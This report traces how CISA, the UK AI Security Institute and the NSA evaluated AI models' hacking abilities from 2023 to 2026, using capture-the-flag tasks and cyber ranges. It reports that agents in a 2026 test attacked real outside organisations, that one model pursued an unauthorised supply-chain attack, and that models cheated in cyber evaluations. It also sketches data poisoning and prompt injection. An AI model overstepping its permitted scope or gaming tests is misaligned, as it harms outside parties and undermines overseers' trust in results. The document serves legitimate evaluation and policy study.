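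CISA had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, but by July it was using the model to search government code for flaws, according to three people quoted in *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which carries out security assessments and hacking exercises across the government, was conducting the search. Two of the sources said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how much code the team had examined or how serious the flaws were.

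The 2026 result is not directly comparable with the 2024 trial, because reading source code is a different task from assessing a network. A large number of flaws is also hard to interpret without knowing how many an ordinary scanner would have found. Even so, CISA doubted in 2024 whether some AI tools were worth the time it took to learn them, and by 2026 it was using a leading model on the government's own code. The change is consistent with the NCSC's shift on vulnerability research between 2024 and 2025.

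### After the roadmap

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, CISA archived the roadmap, apparently in April 2025, and its pages are now marked "ARCHIVE". By then the period the roadmap covered had ended, the order behind it no longer applied, and CISA had finished the last of its one-off tasks under the order by reporting on the vulnerability trial in July 2024. The archiving therefore does not necessarily mean that CISA had rejected the plan.

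Losing staff probably damaged CISA's AI work more than losing the plan did. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, were fired or left after Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). They included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. In August 2026 Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine the effects. They complained that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge.

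Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, planned to hire about 300 people, fewer than a third of the number who had left. By September 2026, roughly 250 candidates were waiting for clearance, and he was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). These figures do not separate AI specialists from other staff, so they don't show whether CISA kept the expertise it set out to build in 2023. CISA probably lost some of that expertise when a third of its staff left.

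The demands on the remaining staff were growing. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) reported that the agency turned to "ruthless" prioritisation in June because it had new AI duties and too few people. In October CISA adopted a strategy that included a year-long review of its capabilities, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026). Andersen set out the agency's goals for the 2027 financial year in an internal memo of 2 November. Geller's *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (2026) summarised them as understanding how infrastructure systems depend on one another, disrupting serious threats and reducing weaknesses that many organisations share. None of these goals is specific to AI, though all of them could include it.

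CISA was also less visible in the government's AI policy. In November 2026 the White House was promoting an AI task force that it said would protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but public discussions of it had left out CISA, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. That is plausible, since working with them is CISA's main job and it had brought some of them together with AI companies in the 2024 exercises. CISA may have had a role behind the scenes, as Trump's June 2026 order had given it a part in the government's work on advanced models.

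Despite the cuts, CISA produced more direct evidence about AI-enabled attacks in late 2026 than it had under the roadmap. On 1 December it published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. The alert named five examples, including PentAGI and HexStrike. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations in the United States.

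The alert draws on CISA's own work with victims, so it is much better evidence than the blog post in Harrison's slides, though it gives no number and does not explain how investigators recognised the tools. CISA found that the tools let attackers hit more organisations and try more routes into each one, but did not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted. It therefore gave familiar advice to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, and give each account only the access it needs.

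## The UK AI Safety Institute and its ties to the intelligence agencies

While the NCSC was forecasting how attackers would use AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was preparing to measure the models' capabilities. DSIT is a civilian ministry that does not gather intelligence. It recruited testers from AI companies and research groups, and planned to draw on GCHQ and other national security staff for knowledge of the threats.

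### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million. When Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of the most capable models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that by September its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them.

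Hogarth wanted outsiders to test the models because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The first danger he named was that a model close to human ability at writing software could increase threats to cybersecurity. He gave the taskforce an advisory board of seven people, three of whom came from national security:

- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
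- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security

The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit. Hogarth explained the mix by saying that several of the risks touched on national security. Keast-Butler connected the taskforce to the NCSC and to GCHQ's knowledge of foreign hackers. Her seat is weak evidence of influence, though, because an adviser may attend a few meetings without changing anything.

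The taskforce turned to outside organisations for technical work. Its main partner on hacking was Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity research and consulting firm. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, ran the project. In October the taskforce signed contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI to study how AI can improve people's abilities in specialised fields, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). The NCSC took up this question, known as uplift, three months later. OpenMined, which joined as a partner that autumn, counted 11 partner organisations with expertise in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. Most of them studied AI, and Trail of Bits was the clearest specialist in hacking.

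### The founding of the institute

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The institute kept the taskforce's researchers, chair and advisory board. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models but would not regulate companies or decide whether they could release a product. It had no power to demand access to models, so it relied on developers' promises to provide it.

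DSIT listed four subjects for early testing: abilities that might help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of human control. It listed help with cybercrime first among the harmful abilities, before biology, chemistry and disinformation. By February 2024 the institute had started testing models before their release and had narrowed its work on misuse to two areas, listed in its third progress report as chemical and biological capabilities and "cyber offense capabilities".

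DSIT justified state involvement by saying that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. This was an overstatement for hacking, since the taskforce had just brought in a private firm to study it, and most of the institute's first hacking tasks came from public student competitions. The argument is stronger for questions about particular attackers. An agency that watches foreign hackers may know which step they usually fail at, and a tester could use that knowledge to choose which of a model's skills to measure.

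The institute's early statements about the intelligence agencies were vague. In the founding paper, DSIT promised to use the expertise of "the defence and national security community" but did not name GCHQ or the NCSC in that passage. In May 2024 the institute wrote that it was developing harder cyber tests with "government national security experts", without naming their employers. However, in a progress report that month, it named Keast-Butler and Collins as members of its advisory board.

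Twelve weeks after the institute launched, the NCSC published a forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase cyberattacks. In a post marking its first year, AISI quoted this forecast and wrote that the government "responded" to it and other warnings by launching the institute. The published assessment cannot have been a reason for the launch, though ministers may have heard something similar in private beforehand.

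### The capture-the-flag tests of May 2024

The institute published its first cyber results on 20 May 2024. It tested models with capture-the-flag tasks, which come from contests where people break into practice systems or solve similar security puzzles. The organisers hide a string of text, the "flag", that a solver can reach only by completing the task. A task might require writing a script or sending a series of queries to a server. The format suits automated testing because a computer can check whether the model has produced the right string.

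AISI (2024) tested five publicly available language models, which it identified only by colour. Each model could write and run code, use a command line and edit files. It had three attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded at least once.

| Tasks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest for high-school students | 83 | The most capable models solved more than half |
| Public contest for university students | 12 | Some success at reverse engineering; no headway on other kinds of task |
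| Private tasks written by experts | 10 | Similar to the public tasks |

The institute included ten unpublished tasks to check whether models were recalling answers from training. Solutions to public contests circulate online, so a model might have seen them. The models did about as well on the unpublished tasks as on the public ones, so the institute thought leaked answers were unlikely to explain the scores, though ten tasks allowed only a rough check.

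The same researchers gave some of the models general computing tasks. The two best models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. They often planned well at first but failed to test their work or correct early mistakes. An intrusion can take days and many dependent steps, so this result was at least as relevant to cyberattack as the contest scores. It was consistent with the judgement of Germany's BSI a month earlier that no available tool could carry out a whole attack.

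The institute did not name the models, so readers could not use the results to check a developer's claims or choose a product. It gave each developer detailed findings and warned that its work did not establish that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

### The joint tests with the United States

In April 2024 the institute agreed to test models jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), its counterpart in the Department of Commerce. US AISI made its own access agreements with developers. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Each ran its own tasks, and both shared their findings with the developer before the release. They published their reports about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's.

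US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the tests in their technical report on Claude. Software sent the model a task description and a list of tools. The model replied with some reasoning and a command, which the software ran in an isolated environment. The model then received the result and chose its next step, and repeated this cycle until it found the flag or reached a limit. The tools included Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program that the NSA developed and later released to the public.

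UK AISI used 47 tasks, 15 from the university contest and 32 private. Experts rated their difficulty on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. On this scale, a "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. An easy task was to forge a certificate so that a fake server appeared to be at a safe address. A harder one was to steal login details from a badly secured terminal and use them to enter another machine.

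US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Cybench includes the time the first human team took to solve each challenge, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. They compared each new model with models already available, which they called reference models.

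| Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

The differences are smaller than they look. The upgraded Claude solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%), and its predecessor solved four (29%). In December the same upgraded Claude was the best reference model, and its apprentice score had risen to 46%, or six of 13 tasks. One more success and one fewer task would account for the whole rise.

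o1 also performed differently on the two institutes' tests. On the American tasks, it solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. On the British tasks, it did slightly worse than Claude, though the difference was within the margin of error. The version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to adapt their software to help it recover. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

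Neither model solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. UK AISI also gave Claude hints on some tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. On one practitioner-to-expert task with three vulnerabilities, Claude consistently found two but could not exploit the third even with more hints. On another, Claude failed to write a working exploit even after the testers supplied the right strategy and part of the code. An attacker relying on Claude in late 2024 therefore still had to supply much of the skill on difficult tasks.

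The tests covered only part of an attack. UK AISI had identified nine areas of skill but, for the Claude report, did not assess social engineering, malicious code or knowledge of critical infrastructure. Yet the NCSC had given its highest uplift rating to social engineering by novices. The institutes had concentrated on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are easy to score, whereas testing whether a phishing email works requires people to read it. UK AISI suggested assessing such skills in studies with human participants.

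The testers also had only brief access to each model, tried one basic agent design, and spent much less than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks. Attackers who have months to experiment may get more from the same model. The institutes called their findings preliminary and wrote that readers should not take them as evidence that a model was safe to release.

Access was another problem. UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the institute probably got only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. That inference rests on what Anthropic did not say, but the concern is reasonable, because a tester who cannot turn off a model's safeguards can mistake a refusal to help for an inability to help.

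The joint tests also involved American security agencies. For o1, US AISI (2024) had experts from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts and comment on how realistic the tasks were. UK AISI described the people who wrote its private tasks only as "internal and external cyber offensive experts", so the public cannot tell whether any of them worked for GCHQ.

### From student contests to hardened networks

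By 2026 these scores were mainly of historical interest. According to the institute's own summary, reported in Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025, models also began to complete tasks that the institute thought would normally require at least ten years of experience. The two sets of scores do not form a single series, because AISI defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years' experience in 2024 but less than a year's in the later summary.

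In spring 2026 the institute had 95 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks in its advanced suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in another, narrower set. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the institute could no longer measure progress reliably on that set once models solved almost all of its tasks.

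The institute therefore relied more on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with services and weaknesses. On a range, the model must carry out a series of dependent steps, as a real intruder would. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In May a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

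Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so criminals could not use it freely. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring them, are a better guide to what criminals can obtain. In July AISI estimated that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than it had measured through most of 2025. But it cautioned that this lag did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

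The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, whose results the institute published on 1 December 2026. It simulates the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The designers gave it stronger security controls than The Last Ones and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

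The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Even so, the result is a large change from 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to exploit a vulnerability that its testers had described to it. The newer models found routes through a network that were not in the testers' plan.

In one cyber test in 2026, testers gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the institute. The institute disclosed this in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October it published an inquiry into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating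 dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. NCSC staff supported the work.

### What a score says about a defended network

A capture-the-flag score measures skill in favourable conditions. The task is guaranteed to have a solution, the system is usually small, and nobody is trying to stop the model. A model that can exploit a particular flaw in a web server every time cannot use that skill against a hospital that has patched the flaw. If the hospital has not patched it, the model may get in, but staff may notice and disconnect the server before the model reaches any patient records.

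The success rates also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. The institutes allowed ten because a user can often check whether an attack has worked and try again. This is realistic for someone developing an exploit on their own computer, but on a monitored network nine failures could set off an alarm. On the American tasks, Claude's success rate was 32.5% with ten attempts and 26.5% with one, while o1's was 45% with ten and 34.5% with one. The single-attempt rate is a better guide to a model's usefulness to an intruder when failures risk detection.

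The automated tests of 2024 did not score models on avoiding detection, which is a separate skill. In other tests, UK AISI found that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could warn a user when a technique might trigger a security alert and suggest how to avoid one. Giving such advice is easier than following it throughout an attack, but the finding suggests that detection would have been a smaller obstacle to a person working with the model than to the model alone.

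Ranges address some of these objections, since a model has to move between machines to complete them. But in the ranges the institute described in July 2026, the attacks begin after the intruder has gained access to the network, so they leave out phishing and other ways of getting in. The ranges the institute used for Mythos Preview in April also had no active defenders or security tools. According to The Decoder, the institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had access to them.

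Zero Energy weakens this objection but does not remove it. The models got past stronger controls, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that they can succeed only on neglected networks. However, one simulated company cannot represent the variety of real ones, and security controls are not the same as a team that investigates strange behaviour. The phrase "every completed run" also excludes any run that did not finish.

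Scores can be too low as well as too high. When AISI raised the amount of text that models could process in an attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens (fragments of words), the models solved about 8% of its tasks that they had not solved before. AISI concluded that testers need long, expensive runs to measure ability. A state could afford even longer runs and have skilled people step in when the model got stuck, as the operators did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

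Models can also score points without the skill a task is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the flag through a fault in the test, for instance, an automated check of only the flag will record a successful attack, so somebody has to read what the model did before trusting the score.

A success on a realistic range is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. It shows that the model can carry out the attack under stated conditions, which defenders can compare with their own networks. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools, and it may soon be out of date. The lack of defences in the institute's ranges may have reassured some organisations in April 2026, but models broke into a hardened range less than eight months later.

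### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous year, renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. The government told the UK Parliament that the institute focused on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse of AI.

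The government now named the institute's security partners, including the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. In 2023 DSIT had referred to the defence and national security community in general terms. But the institute had been testing cyber misuse for at least a year, and the director of GCHQ had been on its advisory board from the start, so as far as hacking was concerned, the new name described work it was already doing.

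The meaning of "security" changed when the institute was renamed. In the founding paper, DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Testing whether a model can help a hacker was therefore a safety matter until the renaming, when it came under security, along with fraud and weapons. A reader who knows only the new name could easily think that the institute's main job is to stop people from hacking AI models.

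In 2023 DSIT promised to test AI's effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy. The government's new list of examples in 2025 included none of these, and the case against the change rests on that omission. Critics can reasonably argue that a chatbot that treats job applicants unfairly harms people even if no criminal or foreign state is involved, and that an institute with close ties to security agencies is likely to neglect such harms.

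Kyle replied to such concerns that government's main job was to keep citizens "safe and protected", and that the institute's expertise would put Britain in a stronger position against people who wanted to use AI against it (Security Informed (2025)). A more practical defence is that an institute with a few dozen researchers has to choose what to work on, and it has a better claim to public money for work that depends on government knowledge than for work that universities can do.

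The institute's later publications don't fully support either side. After the renaming, it published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and how AI affects productivity at work. It also funded 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. These subjects go well beyond crime and espionage. But its index of blog posts lists nothing specifically about bias or discrimination from before or after the renaming, so it seems the institute had done little of the promised work on these subjects before the government dropped the promise.

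Cooperation with the NCSC became more visible. The institute worked with it on how researchers should report ways around a model's safeguards and how defenders could use advanced models. The institute also consulted the NCSC when building its harder ranges, including Zero Energy. That consultation may have been anything from a single conversation to detailed advice on how real intruders behave, but it gave the NCSC some chance to make the tests resemble the networks it defends.

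The NCSC has used the institute's results. On the day the institute published its Zero Energy findings, the NCSC called them "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC also urged them to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment cited no tests, but by December 2026 the agency could point the public to an experiment run by a sister body outside the intelligence services, including its conditions and failures.

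## The NSA's AI Security Center, from guidance to classified testing

General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, five weeks before Britain founded its AI Safety Institute. He said the center would protect AI systems from attack. In June 2026 a later NSA director gained the power to decide which AI models were good enough at hacking to need special handling.

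### An office to protect AI

Nakasone wanted the center to become the NSA's "focal point" for AI security, according to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center*. It would draw on foreign intelligence and help develop good practice, "evaluation methodology" and risk frameworks. He wanted AI to be adopted securely in national security systems and in the companies that supply the US military, where it was being bought and built quickly. He expected foreign adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in it.

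AI security, in his definition, meant protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Suppose a spy targets a model that a defence contractor's engineers use to answer questions about a missile. If the spy slips false documents into the training data, he can make the model learn the wrong thing. If he hides instructions in an email that the model reads, it may do the wrong thing, such as forwarding files to a stranger. If he simply asks the right question, it may reveal part of the design.

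The NSA put the center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The AI center would help companies understand threats to their intellectual property, as Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. Nakasone also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI. The NSA already had a claim to this sort of work as the federal manager for national security systems, with long-standing ties to defence contractors. Nakasone did not say who would lead the center, how large it would be or when it would be fully running.

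The announcement did not discuss how much AI might help a hacker. In context, "evaluation methodology" probably meant ways of checking whether an AI system was secure, although the phrase could also have covered measuring AI's usefulness to hackers.

The center's first guidance, published with partner agencies in April 2024, served the same purpose. It advised organisations on deploying AI systems built by others. In May 2025 the center, CISA and other agencies published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems.

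Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said at a conference in January 2024 that criminals and state hackers were already using commercial chatbots, partly to write phishing messages in better English. Two weeks later the NCSC gave its highest uplift rating to social engineering by novices. The two agencies seem to have seen much the same thing, but Joyce gave no probability or time limit, so nobody can check his remark the way they can check the NCSC's forecast.

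### Commerce tests first

The civilian Department of Commerce made the first agreements to test models for hacking ability. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute (US AISI) signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It used this access for the joint tests with Britain later that year.

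The Congressional Research Service pointed out that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting of the tests. US AISI did publish its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the agreements did not require it to.

### The memorandum of October 2024

In his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, President Biden divided AI testing into civilian and classified work. He made US AISI the main point of contact for AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing for risks including cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Within 180 days, it had to try to test at least two advanced models before their release, including for their ability to aid offensive cyber operations. This was a modest target, because the institute had just tested the upgraded Claude and would test o1 within weeks.

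Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop, through the AI Security Center, "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far models could "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". Testers had to assess uplift, meaning how much a misused model could speed up an attack. This was an additional task for the center, which Nakasone had set up to protect AI from hackers. The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Donald Trump took office, and the public documents do not show whether the NSA met it.

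Agencies that ran safety tests had to send the results to US AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, US AISI would normally be the one to tell the developer and recommend what to do.

Suppose a company offers the government an unreleased model. Commerce's testers try it on public hacking challenges and find that it writes exploits well. The NSA's testers then put it on a copy of a network that a foreign spy service has attacked, and give it a task known to them only from intelligence. The model succeeds, the NSA reports this to US AISI, and US AISI tells the company that the model needs stronger safeguards. If the company's engineers lack security clearances, they would know that their model was dangerous but not which technique to block. Biden's memorandum did not settle how officials should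 handle this.

US AISI also had no say in whether a model suited the government's own national security work, which agencies judged for themselves. The NSA could therefore examine the same model twice, to see how much it would help an enemy and how much it would help the NSA.

On 20 November 2024 US AISI set up a group to coordinate the testers, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It chaired the group itself. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from these departments:

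- Defense, including the NSA and the department's office for digital technology and AI
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members were to develop new tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. It gave the NSA a formal place in a civilian-led group. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

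### Mythos and the argument over who should test

President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the NSA was already using an Anthropic model. At the time, the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". The department and Anthropic disagreed over limits the company had placed on military uses of its models. In May, US Cyber Command was working to get leading commercial models onto its top-secret networks. Lieutenant General Charles Moore, a former deputy commander, considered this necessary for both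 attack and defence, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*.

Commerce was also extending its own testing. Its institute, by then renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the institute had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements covered tests before and after release. Developers could also supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This makes testers less likely to mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

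A civilian office had agreements with five major developers by early May. Later that month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* described plans for the NSA to run classified tests of models before their release, and presented them as a sign that the White House wanted the intelligence agencies to lead. It also cited a Washington Post report that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed about who should evaluate models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wanted Commerce to have a role.

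Commerce had the agreements and a record of publishing its tests, while the NSA knew how real intruders work and had classified networks to test on. Biden's memorandum had tried to use both agencies' strengths, so the dispute in 2026 was mostly about who would be in charge.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on the subject in May but rejected the text hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Executive Order 14409, which Trump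 signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a standard set of classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

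They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the order, as published by the White House, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described the period as up to a month before public release, which can understate how early the government sees a model. If a company gives banks and power companies a model two months before everyone else, officials could have it three months before the public.

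Commerce, which led under Biden, now has only a consulting role. BGR noted that the May draft named the director of NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, whereas the signed order put the Secretary of Commerce first. The change raised the rank of the official whom the agencies must consult.

| | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | Commerce leads unclassified testing and deals with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the system; Commerce advises |
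| NSA's task | Build classified tests of help with cyberattack | Help build the classified benchmark; its director decides which models are "covered" |
| Subjects | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and other risks | Cyber capability |
| Access before release | Voluntary, with no fixed period | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Results | To Commerce within 30 days | To developers "as appropriate" |

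Both systems are voluntary, and Trump's order states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing or approval. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had reportedly led opposition to the May draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the NSA defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The British institute's work suggests that the last concern is justified, because models solved additional tasks when testers gave them five times as much text to work with. Thirty days may be enough to run planned tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

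The NSA also got the defensive task of working with the Treasury and CISA to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

The order does not name the AI Security Center. Trump named it three days later in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, but for work close to its original purpose. He told the NSA, through the center, and several other agencies to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI, including by testing jointly with them. The center was assigned classified testing in 2024, so it is probably involved in the new benchmark, but the public documents do not show which part of the NSA runs the benchmark.

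### The framework of August 2026

In early August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know roughly what it is for, but not how well a model must do to cross the threshold or which companies have joined.

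"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland. He did not say which companies were taking part, or whether any had yet given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's ordinary service to running a copy inside a government network. A company may be able to see what the NSA types into its service, which the agency has good reason to avoid if it wants to use secret methods in its tests.

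The White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, an odd gap for a system meant to catch dangerous hacking ability early. A company can add safeguards to a closed model after release, or withdraw it, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Testing an open-weight model can therefore prevent its misuse only before release. The immediate loss may be small, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their makers would be unlikely to give them to the NSA first.

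The center changed its name in autumn 2026. Trump began to call AI "super intelligence" that September (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government adopted the term even though some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. A 20 October press release (NSA, 2026) calls the office the Super Intelligence Security Center and gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

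The release announced guidance of the kind the center had been publishing since 2024. The guidance set out ten practices for dealing with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into a system. The subject was topical because agents in a British test that year had acted against real organisations outside the institute.

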